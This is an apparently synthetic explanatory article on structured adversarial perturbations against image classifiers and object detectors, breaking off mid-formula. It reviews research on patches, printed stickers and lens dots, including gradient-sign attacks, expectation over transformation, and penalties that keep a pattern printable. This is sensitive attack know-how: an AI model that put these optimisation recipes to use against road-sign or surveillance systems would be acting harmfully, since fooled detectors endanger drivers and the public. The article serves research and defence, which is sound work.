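# Structured adversarial perturbations: patches, objects and printed marks, and why spatial structure matters in the physical world

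## What is a structured adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the best-known perturbations are adjustments to every pixel that are too small for a person to notice. A structured adversarial perturbation instead occupies one bounded, coherent region, in a form that someone could print, build or draw. A sticker on a road sign or a patterned spectacle frame can be one. People can usually see a structured perturbation but have no reason to think it changes what the object is.

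In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies structured adversarial perturbations as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a trained model's input but not its training data or parameters.

### From a gradient to a wrong answer

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier converts its scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and predicts the class with the highest probability. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, so one image can yield twenty predictions or none. An attack can fool a detector by changing the label on a box or by making the box disappear.

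Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as J(X, y) = −log p(y|X), where p(y|X) is the probability that the network assigns to class y for image X. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. In training, the adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and the training algorithm changes them in small steps to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image. This gives 150,528 slopes, one per colour value, and the sign of each slope shows whether raising or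 lowering that value would increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true class, θ the network's weights, ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and ε the size of the step. Every value in the image moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon". An attacker who wants a particular wrong class t computes the loss for t and subtracts the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both versions. Kurakin and colleagues also take many small steps instead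 of one large one, and clip the image after each step so that no value differs from its original by more than ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps matter. If the model has n weights of average magnitude m, a step of this kind shifts the output by εmn, which can be large even when ε is tiny because n is very large. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already measured the difference on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but left 51% of them correctly classified, while perturbations chosen for the model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. Linearity may not be the whole explanation. Guesmi,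 Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, list rival accounts and report no consensus.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls cases of partial knowledge "gray-box". Papers use these terms loosely. For example, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) call one of the attacks in *Adversarial Patch* black-box because they optimised the patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. They still used gradients from the first four networks, but none from the fifth. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another, which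 Szegedy and colleagues had also reported.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Their success rates are not comparable. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has many closely related classes, so an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised a small square of noise near the corner of a photograph. The attack succeeded in 79% of trials when the target class needed at least 90% confidence, in 91% when it only had to rank first, and in 98% when any wrong class counted.

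A digital attack edits the pixel values that go into the model, while a physical attack changes the scene or the optics and reaches the model through a sensor. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) places digital attacks after the camera has formed the image and physical attacks before or during that step.

A "physically realisable" perturbation has a form that someone could make in the world, whether or not anyone has made and tested it. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated stickers and spectacle frames on digital photographs, set aside questions of viewpoint and printing, and used "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably. This was defensible in a paper about defence, because an attacker who doesn't have to deal with the limits of printing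 is, if anything, a stronger opponent. But it can mislead readers of attack papers, because a patch that works when software pastes it into an image file may do nothing on a wall.

The noise squares in *LaVAN*, for example, look like stickers, but Karmon and colleagues state that they did not attempt a physical attack. Moving a square by one pixel was enough to restore the correct answer. The success rates above also come from a version whose values could fall outside the valid image range, so no printer could reproduce it.

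Physical tests also vary in how realistic they are. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) distinguish a lab test, with the camera at set distances and angles, from a field test, in which they drive a car towards the sign. Researchers are still studying how patches behave once in place. *AdvScene* (2026) examines how well a fixed patch works as distance, viewpoint and surroundings change, though it uses digital reconstructions of scenes.

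### Two budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another one, so every attack has a budget, usually a limit on a norm that measures the size of the difference x′ − x. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change in L2 norm that produced a wrong answer, and Goodfellow and colleagues capped the L-infinity norm at a value ε. Both approaches let the attacker change every pixel as long as the norm stays small. The limit is usually meant to ensure that a person notices little or nothing, and Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to at most 16 on the 0–255 scale for that reason.

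The alternative is to cap the area and allow any values inside it. Brown and colleagues argue that this suits a real attacker better, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who does see the sticker may take it for art. Wu and colleagues use a rectangle of fixed size, which they describe as similar to an L0 budget with the added requirement that the pixels be contiguous. Without that requirement, an L0 budget of 2,500 pixels would allow 2,500 specks scattered across the photograph, which nobody could stick to a road sign.

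A formula with a mask expresses the area budget:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ T(δ)

- x is the original image and x′ the altered one.
- m is the mask, a grid of the same shape as the image, with ones inside the chosen region and zeros everywhere else.
- δ is the content of the patch, the part that the attacker optimises.
- T is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a shift, that places the content in the image. When T moves the patch, the mask moves with it.
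- ⊙ means multiplication value by value.

The first term keeps the photograph outside the region and blanks it inside, and the second fills the blank. If T changes nothing, this is the formula in *LaVAN*. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas the fast gradient sign method adds to them. Eykholt and colleagues also use a mask, but they add the perturbation to the image of the sign. They use a mask because someone who tampers with a road sign can't control the background, which also changes as the camera moves.

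The mask fixes where the perturbation lies but not its texture. Spatial coherence also requires neighbouring points to vary smoothly or in large blocks, so a square of pixel-by-pixel static satisfies the formula without being spatially coherent.

The two kinds of perturbation have different budgets. On the 224 by 224 image, noise of 8/255 changes every value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value it covers by 0.5 affects only about 5% of the image, but changes those values about 16 times as much as the noise does.

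| | Noise on every value | 50 by 50 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 5% |
| Values changed | 150,528 | 7,500 |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| L2 norm | about 12 | about 43 |
| Sum of all changes | about 4,720 | 3,750 |

The L2 norm of the noise is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12. For the patch it is 0.5 times the square root of 7,500, or about 43, and it is higher still if 0.5 is only the average change and the changes vary. The patch therefore has a larger L2 norm than the noise even though it changes far fewer values. Noise with the same L2 norm as the patch would have to change every value in the image by about 28/255, well beyond the limit that Kurakin and colleagues set.

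The bottom row is relevant to the linear argument. If a linear model's weights are about equally large everywhere, the most a perturbation can shift the output is proportional to the total size of its changes. By this measure, the patch can shift the output roughly four-fifths as much as the noise can, while changing only a twentieth of the pixels. Real networks are not linear, so this is a rough guide at best.

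Defenses against one perturbation budget work poorly against the other. Wu and colleagues trained face-recognition models to withstand small changes to every pixel, then attacked them with simulated spectacle frames covering 6.5% of the image. Under the stronger attacks, even the best of these models fell below 40% accuracy.

### Patches, objects and printed marks

Structured perturbations come in three main forms:

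- A patch is a bounded image region whose content the attacker may change freely; in the world it is usually a flat sticker or print.
- An adversarial object is a three-dimensional thing whose shape or surface the attacker optimises to make a model err from many viewpoints.
- A printed mark is a signature, watermark, doodle, logo or piece of text that serves as the perturbation.

These categories overlap. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to pass for graffiti, so they are constructed as patches but look like marks. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes patches in the form of QR codes, where the attacker has to work within a pattern that people already recognise.

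"Signature" here means a printed or drawn mark. It is not a standard name for a type of attack. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by what carries the perturbation, including stickers, clothing, make-up, 3D-printed objects and projected light, but does not list signatures. In computer security, the word usually means a pattern that identifies known malicious software.

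### The early years, 2013 to 2018

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks in December 2013, and a year later the fast gradient sign method made them quick to compute. This early work assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly to the model. In July 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. The same year Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Kurakin and colleagues noted that the frames allowed large changes to a few pixels, while their own method allowed small changes to all of them.

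*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute that followed. In 2017 Lu and colleagues claimed that physical attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view. Athalye and colleagues soon produced robust examples, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, and Eykholt and colleagues did the same with stickers on a stop sign. Lu and colleagues then found that the altered stop signs did not fool the best object detectors at the time. Both sides were partly right, because the sticker attack had been designed for classifiers rather than detectors.

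In December 2017, Brown and colleagues published their universal patch, a single design meant to work in any scene. *LaVAN* followed in January 2018 with purely digital patches that covered about 2% of the image. By June 2018, *DPatch* had extended patch attacks from classifiers to object detectors.

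## Why does spatial structure help an attack survive printing and photography?

Before a printed pattern reaches the model, it passes through a printer, a lens and a sensor, and software usually crops and rescales the photograph. The usual case for patches, objects and printed marks is that a spatially coherent pattern comes through this chain better than fine noise does. That case rests on four claims:

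- **Control:** an attacker can alter a surface, but not the background behind it or the array of pixels inside the camera.
- **Alignment:** noise tuned to exact pixels fails when the view shifts.
- **Resolution:** a sensor averages away fine detail.
- **Colour:** printers and cameras change colour values by more than a small noise budget.

All four are partly true, but they support different kinds of structure.

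### Unprepared noise on paper

Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 experiment is a useful baseline because they did nothing to help their noise survive printing and photography. They printed clean and perturbed photographs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the sheets in normal indoor light with a handheld phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Software found the QR codes in the corners of each sheet, straightened the photograph and cut the pictures out. Each test used 102 images.

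The destruction rate is the share of adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after they are printed and photographed. The calculation includes only images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when perturbed, so a rate of zero means that every attack survived.

They compared the fast gradient sign method with two methods that take many small steps. The basic iterative method steps away from the true class, and the least-likely-class method steps towards whichever class the network considered least likely for that picture. With a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed images was as follows:

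| Method | Correct on image files | Correct on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the three methods. The iterative least-likely-class method was almost perfect as a digital attack but the weakest after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera disturb. A second test supports this explanation. When they kept only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method but fell to 5.1% for the fast method.

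The experiment can't separate two explanations for the results in the table: the fast method's noise may survive better because it is coarser or because it is stronger. The iterative patterns do look finer, but the fast method also pushes every value to the limit of the budget, while the iterative methods often stop short of it. Strength clearly matters, since cutting the budget from 16 to 2 raised the fast method's destruction rate from 12.5% to 61.1%.

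It also provides little evidence about changes of viewpoint, because the camera faced the page and the software put each picture back in its original frame. It does show that unstructured noise can survive an ordinary printer and phone. When the noise was made with the fast method and a budget of 16, the classifier got nearly two-thirds of the photographs wrong, compared with about a fifth of the clean ones.

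### Control

Kurakin and colleagues printed the whole picture, background included, so they could alter every part of it. On a road, an attacker can alter the sign but not the sky behind it, so Eykholt and colleagues used a mask to confine their perturbation to the sign.

For attacks on objects, the claim is nearly true by definition, but only in the sense that the pattern must lie within a limited part of the image (locality). The pattern doesn't have to be smooth or in one piece.

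Confining a perturbation also has a drawback. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked one photograph of a stop sign and one of a face, first by changing the whole image and then by changing only the sign or the face. Both versions fooled the detector, but the face needed slightly larger changes when the attack had to stay within it. Two photographs can only illustrate the point, but the result fits the linear argument, in which an attacker who can change fewer values has to change each of them more. Attackers confine the perturbation because they can't reach the rest of the scene, not because confining it makes it stronger.

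How much an attacker controls also depends on what they can touch. Someone with access to the camera can put a sticker on the lens and alter the whole view, and someone with a lamp can change how an out-of-reach surface looks.

### Alignment

The noise squares in *LaVAN* stopped working when moved by one pixel. The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues suggests why. In that model, correctly aligned noise shifts the output by εmn, where ε is the size of each noise value, n is the number of weights and m is their average magnitude. If the noise moves so that each value is multiplied by a weight it was not chosen for, about half the contributions have the wrong sign, and the shift typically falls to about εm√n. For an image of 150,528 values, √n is about 388, so the noise would lose more than 99% of its effect.

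The loss is smaller in real networks, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar influence on the output. But small shifts still affect a smooth pattern less. A uniform block 20 pixels wide that moves one pixel sideways still covers 95% of the area it covered before.

*LaVAN* is a harsher test than a moving camera, though, because it moved the square of noise across the photograph. When a camera shifts in front of a printed picture, the noise and the picture move together. Most image classifiers of the period were convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position, so shifting the whole scene by a whole number of pixels changes their response comparatively little. Rotation, a change of scale or a shift by a fraction of a pixel does more damage, because each recorded pixel then mixes several printed ones. For example, a shift of half a pixel both across and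 down makes each new pixel the average of four old ones, which halves the strength of independent noise but leaves the inside of a uniform block unchanged. Much of the damage from misalignment therefore happens the same way as the damage from low resolution, by averaging neighbouring pixels, but is milder.

Besides making the pattern smooth, an attacker can make it tolerate misalignment by optimising its average effect over many random shifts, rotations and scales, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Misalignment is a much smaller obstacle to a pattern optimised this way than to noise computed for one fixed view, for which it is a serious problem.

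### Resolution

The resolution claim is the easiest to put into numbers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from above, and they calculate how much of a decal's detail an airborne camera can record:

r = Rg / s

- R is the number of pattern elements along one side of the decal. An element is the smallest square whose colour the attacker can set.
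- s is the length of that side in metres.
- g is the width of ground, in metres, that one image pixel covers.
- r is the number of pattern elements per image pixel along one side.

Their decal had 256 elements across 2.0 metres, so each element was about 8 millimetres wide. Each camera pixel covered 56 millimetres, which gives r = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 elements per pixel width. Each pixel therefore averages r², or about 51, elements over its area. The decal has 65,536 elements, but in the image it spans only about 36 by 36 pixels, fewer than 1,300.

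If each element is independently black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the values have a standard deviation of 0.5 around a mid-grey. Averaging N independent values divides the standard deviation by √N. Each camera pixel averages r² = 51 elements, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of r, to 0.07, and the camera records a nearly even grey. A large black block stays at 0 in any pixel it covers completely, because all 51 elements there are black. To be sure of covering a whole pixel wherever the pixel grid falls, the block must be at least two pixels wide, which is about 15 elements or 11 centimetres.

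For a given camera, g grows in proportion to distance, so doubling the distance doubles r and halves the remaining noise. At about a seventh of the distance in the example, r falls to 1 and the averaging stops. A sensor therefore averages away fine detail only beyond some distance, which depends on the camera and the size of the print. Shrestha and colleagues account for this by blurring the pattern according to r during optimisation, so that the attack doesn't depend on detail the camera would lose.

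Kurakin and colleagues have evidence that averaging weakens attacks in practice. They applied simple digital transformations, one at a time, to 1,000 images attacked with a perturbation budget of 16. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the adversarial examples made with iterative methods, though none of the transformations destroyed every attack.

However, the calculation concerns only contrast, and contrast alone doesn't fool a model. A plain grey square, for example, passes through a coarse sensor perfectly. Averaging favours large blocks, but a pattern made of large blocks has fewer values for the optimiser to adjust, so the attacker has less freedom in designing it.

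### Colour

Noise with a budget of 8 changes each colour value by at most 3% of its range. An office printer's colours can easily be off by more than that, so it seems that the printing error must obscure the noise.

Printing and photography can make a picture paler or darker without removing the adversarial noise. Suppose they turn each pixel value x into kx + b. If the attack adds a perturbation δ, the clean picture becomes kx + b and the perturbed one becomes k(x + δ) + b, so the difference between them is kδ. If k is 0.8, noise of 8 becomes noise of 6.4, however large b is. Kurakin and colleagues tested changes in brightness and contrast digitally and measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that were no longer misclassified after the change. It stayed below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods, and below 20% for the least-likely-class method.

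Errors that vary unpredictably from pixel to pixel do more harm to an attack, as do errors that map different inputs to the same output. For example, a printer replaces colours it can't reproduce with ones at the edge of its range, so a pixel and its perturbed version may print identically.

Even these errors are not always fatal. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put a real printer and phone inside the optimisation loop. At each step they:

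1. printed the current version of six perturbed photographs on one sheet;
2. photographed the sheet with a hand-held phone and cropped out the pictures;
3. ran the classifier on the crops and computed the loss;
4. took the gradient with respect to the photographed pixels and applied its sign directly to the image file, as if the printer and camera had changed nothing.

The shortcut in the last step works because brightening a pixel in the file generally brightens it in the photograph. The gradient may have the wrong size, but the method uses only its sign.

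The classifier got five of the six clean prints right. Ordinary iterative noise with a budget of 4 left none of the six correct as files but three correct on paper. After 12 steps through the printer, noise with the same budget left none correct on paper, and noise with a budget of 2 left two correct. The noise had adapted to this chain, since the budget-4 version left three of the six correct when the researchers fed the files directly to the classifier.

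This is the main counterexample to the view that physical attacks need coherent patterns, since noise spread over the whole picture, too faint for people to notice, worked on paper. But the change from three correct images to none is based on only three photographs. The camera hardly moved, and an attacker would need access to the same kind of printer and camera and would have to print at every step. The resolution was also high. Six pictures of 300 by 300 pixels contain 540,000 pixels, so if they filled even a tenth of a 12-megapixel photograph, the camera had about two pixels for every printed one. The experiment therefore counters the claim about colour but hardly tests the one about resolution. Xu and colleagues think misalignment from imperfect cropping is one reason their physical attack remained much weaker than the digital one.

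According to Guesmi and colleagues, Jan's team printed and rephotographed a large set of images, trained a model on the pairs to simulate these distortions, and optimised whole-image perturbations against the simulation. The team then photographed the prints at 15-degree intervals from −60 to 60 degrees.

Colour error mainly favours strong changes over weak ones. It favours local patterns only indirectly, because strong changes everywhere would destroy the picture, so an attacker has to keep them within a small area. Even a local pattern may not need strong changes. In a driving simulator, Xu and colleagues limited a patch to changes of 8/255 and reduced an object detector's average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 43.3% to 4.2%. A patch with no such limit reduced it to zero. The simulator distorts images in its own way, but it does not reproduce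 the colour errors of printing.

### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, a year after the first experiments with printed noise, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier experiments had left out the camera's movement, the factor that matters most for a car. A pattern might work from one distance and fail from all the others, in which case a car approaching a sign would misread it in a few frames and read it correctly in the rest.

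They photographed 180 real stop signs from a car window. They perturbed 100 of the photographs to fool an object detector and another 30 to fool a traffic-sign classifier, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances stand for several metres on a road. They used the fast gradient sign method with a very large budget (51 on the 0–255 scale), an iterative version, and the L-BFGS method that Szegedy and colleagues had introduced. The figures show how often the model still recognised a stop sign:

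| Model and printed image | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, clean sign | 65% | 28% |
| Detector, fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Detector, iterative | 29% | 27% |
| Detector, L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier, clean sign | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier, fast gradient sign | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier, iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier, L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The iterative attack on the detector more than halved recognition at 0.5 metres but made no real difference at 1.5 metres. Its destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% between those distances. This is what the resolution claim predicts for a fine pattern.

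Against the classifier, however, the fast method worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to texture, since the patterns that fooled the classifier were generally coarser than those that fooled the detector, and so easier to see from a distance. If they are right, one experiment shows both halves of the resolution claim. But the evidence for the second half is only a fall from nine recognised signs out of 30 (30%) to two (7%).

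The detector's results have a similar weakness. At 1.5 metres it missed 72 of the 100 clean signs, leaving only 28 that an attack could make it miss. It also found 65% of the clean signs in prints photographed at the nearer distance but only 11% in the same cropped images as files, probably because the crops had no contrasting background. Photographing the prints therefore changed more than the quality of the noise, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

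The larger problem was that none of these attacks had been built to withstand a change of view. Lu and colleagues knew this and asked in their abstract whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions, though their title was much more confident.

Researchers at OpenAI produced a picture of a cat that a classifier got wrong at several scales, with only a slight blurring of the fur. They then produced another that also withstood rotation but had obvious artefacts. Athalye and colleagues did the same with solid objects by rendering an object from many sampled viewpoints and adjusting its surface to fool the classifier across them.

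In December, three of the four Illinois researchers who had written the July paper reported an attack. Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each film. They used the 60 frames from 12 of the films to design a single pattern that lowered the detector's average stop-sign score. A tiny change had been enough for a single photograph, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily. Adding a penalty for departing from the original sign changed how the pattern looked but did not make the alteration small.

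The researchers designed three such patterns, all of which reliably fooled the detector when software pasted them into video. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch sign and drove past it. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was by far the most extreme, did better, though the researchers wondered whether poor contrast between the sign and a tree behind it had helped.

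So the July paper was right about the attacks it tested, but it shouldn't have generalised from them. Optimising over many views largely overcomes the alignment problem in digital tests, but it requires a large, visible change. The two weaker signs also show that passing such a test doesn't guarantee success on a road.

### Is coherence necessary, or only helpful?

A typical sticker is local and contiguous (all in one piece), and it may also be smooth or made of large blocks. When a sticker works, we can't tell which of these properties mattered. Attacks that lack one or more of these properties are more informative.

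Low-frequency perturbations are smooth but aren't confined to one part of the image. Spatial frequency describes how quickly values alternate across an image, so static has a high frequency and a gradual change from light to dark has a low one. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, 2018) and Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, 2019) restricted digital perturbations to low frequencies but let them spread over the whole image. By the averaging calculation, such a pattern should pass through a coarse sensor about as well as a block does, because the elements within each pixel have nearly the same value. At a small perturbation budget, random colour error could still disrupt it. Digital tests can't show how much each effect would matter after printing and photography.

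Lens stickers provide a physical test. The researchers behind *Adversarial camera stickers* printed small opaque dots on transparent film and put the film over the lens, where each dot appears as a large translucent blur. They model the effect of one dot on a pixel x as

x′ = (1 − α) x + α γ, with α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

where γ is the colour of the dot, α is its opacity at that pixel, α_max is its greatest opacity, d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by the square of its radius, and β controls how sharply the edge fades. This is the mask formula for a patch with a soft edge. The researchers fitted the size, opacity and fade to photographs of 50 real dots, and left the optimiser free to choose only the positions and one of ten colours for each dot.

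Here the optics force the pattern to be smooth. Below a certain size, a smaller printed dot produced a fainter blur, not a smaller one, so fine patterns were impossible. The attack still worked with six dots. It was tested on five pairs of object and target class, each filmed for 1,000 frames from various angles and distances. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 52% of frames and the correct answer in 27%. Ordinary blur would be unlikely to produce one chosen class out of a thousand so often. One pair was a lenient test, though, because "space bar" is close to a correct answer for a computer keyboard.

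The dots are smooth but not contiguous, and they don't lie on the object. They also reverse the alignment problem, because the pattern stays fixed to the sensor while the object moves behind it. The optimiser therefore has to find dots that work for many positions of the object.

*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, reports the strongest results for a whole-image attack. It distinguishes robust features, which still predict a class after noise is added, from non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile and differ from one network to another. When noise was added to a picture of a black swan, the network's attention moved from the texture of the feathers to the neck, head and beak, and it stayed on much the same regions in photographs of the print. The attack uses three networks at once to extract robust features of the target class,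 then blends them into the parts of the picture on which the original prediction most depends.

They printed 100 of the resulting images on 10-centimetre squares and photographed them from 10 centimetres away. ResNet-50, one of the three networks used to build the attack, gave the chosen wrong class for 100% of the image files and 87% of the photographs. Under the same conditions, the success rates of two patch attacks fell from 88% to 41% and 37%.

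Wang and colleagues also varied the camera angle. The success rates below are averages over the three networks used to build the attacks, and the last column is the rate at 45 degrees divided by the rate at 15.

| Attack | 15 degrees | 45 degrees | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features, whole image | 79% | 56% | 71% |
| CleanSheet, whole image | 42% | 31% | 74% |
| Textured patch | 41% | 32% | 78% |
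| Copy/paste patch | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| Reflected light | 41% | 19% | 46% |

The robust-feature attack does best at every angle, but it loses about the same share of its success as the patches do. The patches didn't hold up clearly better than the two whole-image attacks, which suggests that locality by itself doesn't protect an attack against changes of angle.

The experiment is an easier test for whole-image attacks than a street would be. The attacker printed the entire picture, so the experiment did not test the control claim, and the greatest distance was 20 centimetres. The robust-feature attack is also more structured than "whole image" suggests. It uses a mask, and the optimisation penalises the mask's total size and differences between neighbouring mask values. The perturbation may appear anywhere, but these penalties favour smooth regions that don't cover the whole image. Together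 with the swan example, this suggests that shape and coarse detail survive better than fine texture, as the resolution claim would predict.

Attacks with light and shadow show that smoothness isn't sufficient either. The inside of a shadow or a spot of reflected light is smooth almost by nature and doesn't need to be printed. But Wang and colleagues rate a shadow attack, a laser-beam attack and a reflected-light attack as the least robust to changing conditions, and the reflected-light attack's success rate fell by more than half between 15 and 45 degrees. They appear to have tested that attack with printed pictures of the effect instead of a lamp, so changes in real lighting can't explain the drop. Outdoors, such changes would make the attack even harder.

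Designing a perturbation within the camera's limits does not guarantee that it will work. Shrestha and colleagues removed detail too fine for the camera and used colours that their printer could reproduce, but none of their printed decals worked. Their test was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

Locality follows from the control claim, with some indirect support from colour, but an attacker who can reach the lens doesn't need locality. The resolution claim supports smoothness at a distance, and the alignment claim supports it to a lesser degree. An attacker working close to the camera can do without smoothness, as Xu and colleagues did.

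None of the four claims requires the pattern to be contiguous. Each piece has to be large enough to span a pixel or two at the camera's distance, but several separate stickers can meet this requirement as well as one. A single piece is easier to print and place, which may be the main reason so many attacks use one.

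## How is a patch optimised to work in front of a camera?

A pattern computed from a single photograph tends to fail when the camera moves, as the early stop-sign tests found. To avoid this, attackers train a patch on many images, much as engineers train a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only the patch changes. Starting from random colours, the attacker's software repeats these steps, often thousands of times:

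1. Take a batch of images and, for each one, transform the patch at random by rotating it, resizing it, changing its brightness and contrast, or adding noise.
2. Paste the transformed patch into each image.
3. Run the model on the altered images.
4. Compute the loss for each image and take the average.
5. Use the gradient of the average loss to change each colour value in the patch by a small step.

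This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. For a patch, Brown and colleagues use a version that amounts to

δ* = arg max over δ of E[ log p(y′ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

- δ is the content of the patch, and δ* is the best content found.
- x is a random training image, l a random location in it, and t a random transformation.
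- A transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at that location.
- p(y′ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target class, y′.
- E is the average over all the random choices.

Nobody can average over every possible view, so the software estimates the average from a sample and draws new views at each step.

The logarithm heavily penalises complete failures. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.5 from both. Both have the same average probability, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores better.

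Step 5 needs slopes for the patch's pixels, but the model gives slopes for the pixels of the finished image. Rotation, resizing and changes of light make each image pixel a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant, so the software can work back from these slopes to those for the patch. When a view shrinks the patch, one image pixel covers several patch pixels, and its slope shifts them all in the same direction. Training on distant views therefore encourages some smoothness even without a separate rule for it.

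Athalye and colleagues tested EOT digitally on 1,000 photographs, with perturbations spread over the whole image. For each photograph, they picked a target class at random and tested 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier chose the target in 96.4% of views and the correct class in 0.9%, compared with 70% correct for the unaltered photographs. The test views came from the same distribution as the training views, which made a high score easier to get than in front of a camera.

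Expectation over transformation (EOT) rules out patterns that work from only one view, so the perturbation usually has to be stronger. Athalye and colleagues found that tolerating rotations of up to 30 degrees required a smaller perturbation than tolerating rotation, shifting and resizing together.

### Smooth patterns and printable colours

The loop can still produce fine static, or colours that no printer can make. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) added two penalties to the loss to discourage both. Total variation, which Guesmi and colleagues trace to earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, penalises the static, and a new non-printability score penalises the unprintable colours.

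Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, write total variation as

TV = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

where pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. The formula compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. A plain patch scores zero. A 100 by 100 patch of random black and white pixels scores about 8,500, while the same area filled with random black and white blocks, each 10 pixels wide, scores about 900.

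The total variation penalty mainly removes fine detail, which needs many edges. It still allows sharp edges. A row of pixels that jumps from black to white has the same total variation as one that passes gradually through grey, because the small differences add up to the same amount.

The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colours are from a list of colours that a printer can reproduce. Thys and colleagues take the distance from each pixel p to the nearest colour c on the list and add up the distances:

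NPS = Σₚ min_c |p − c|

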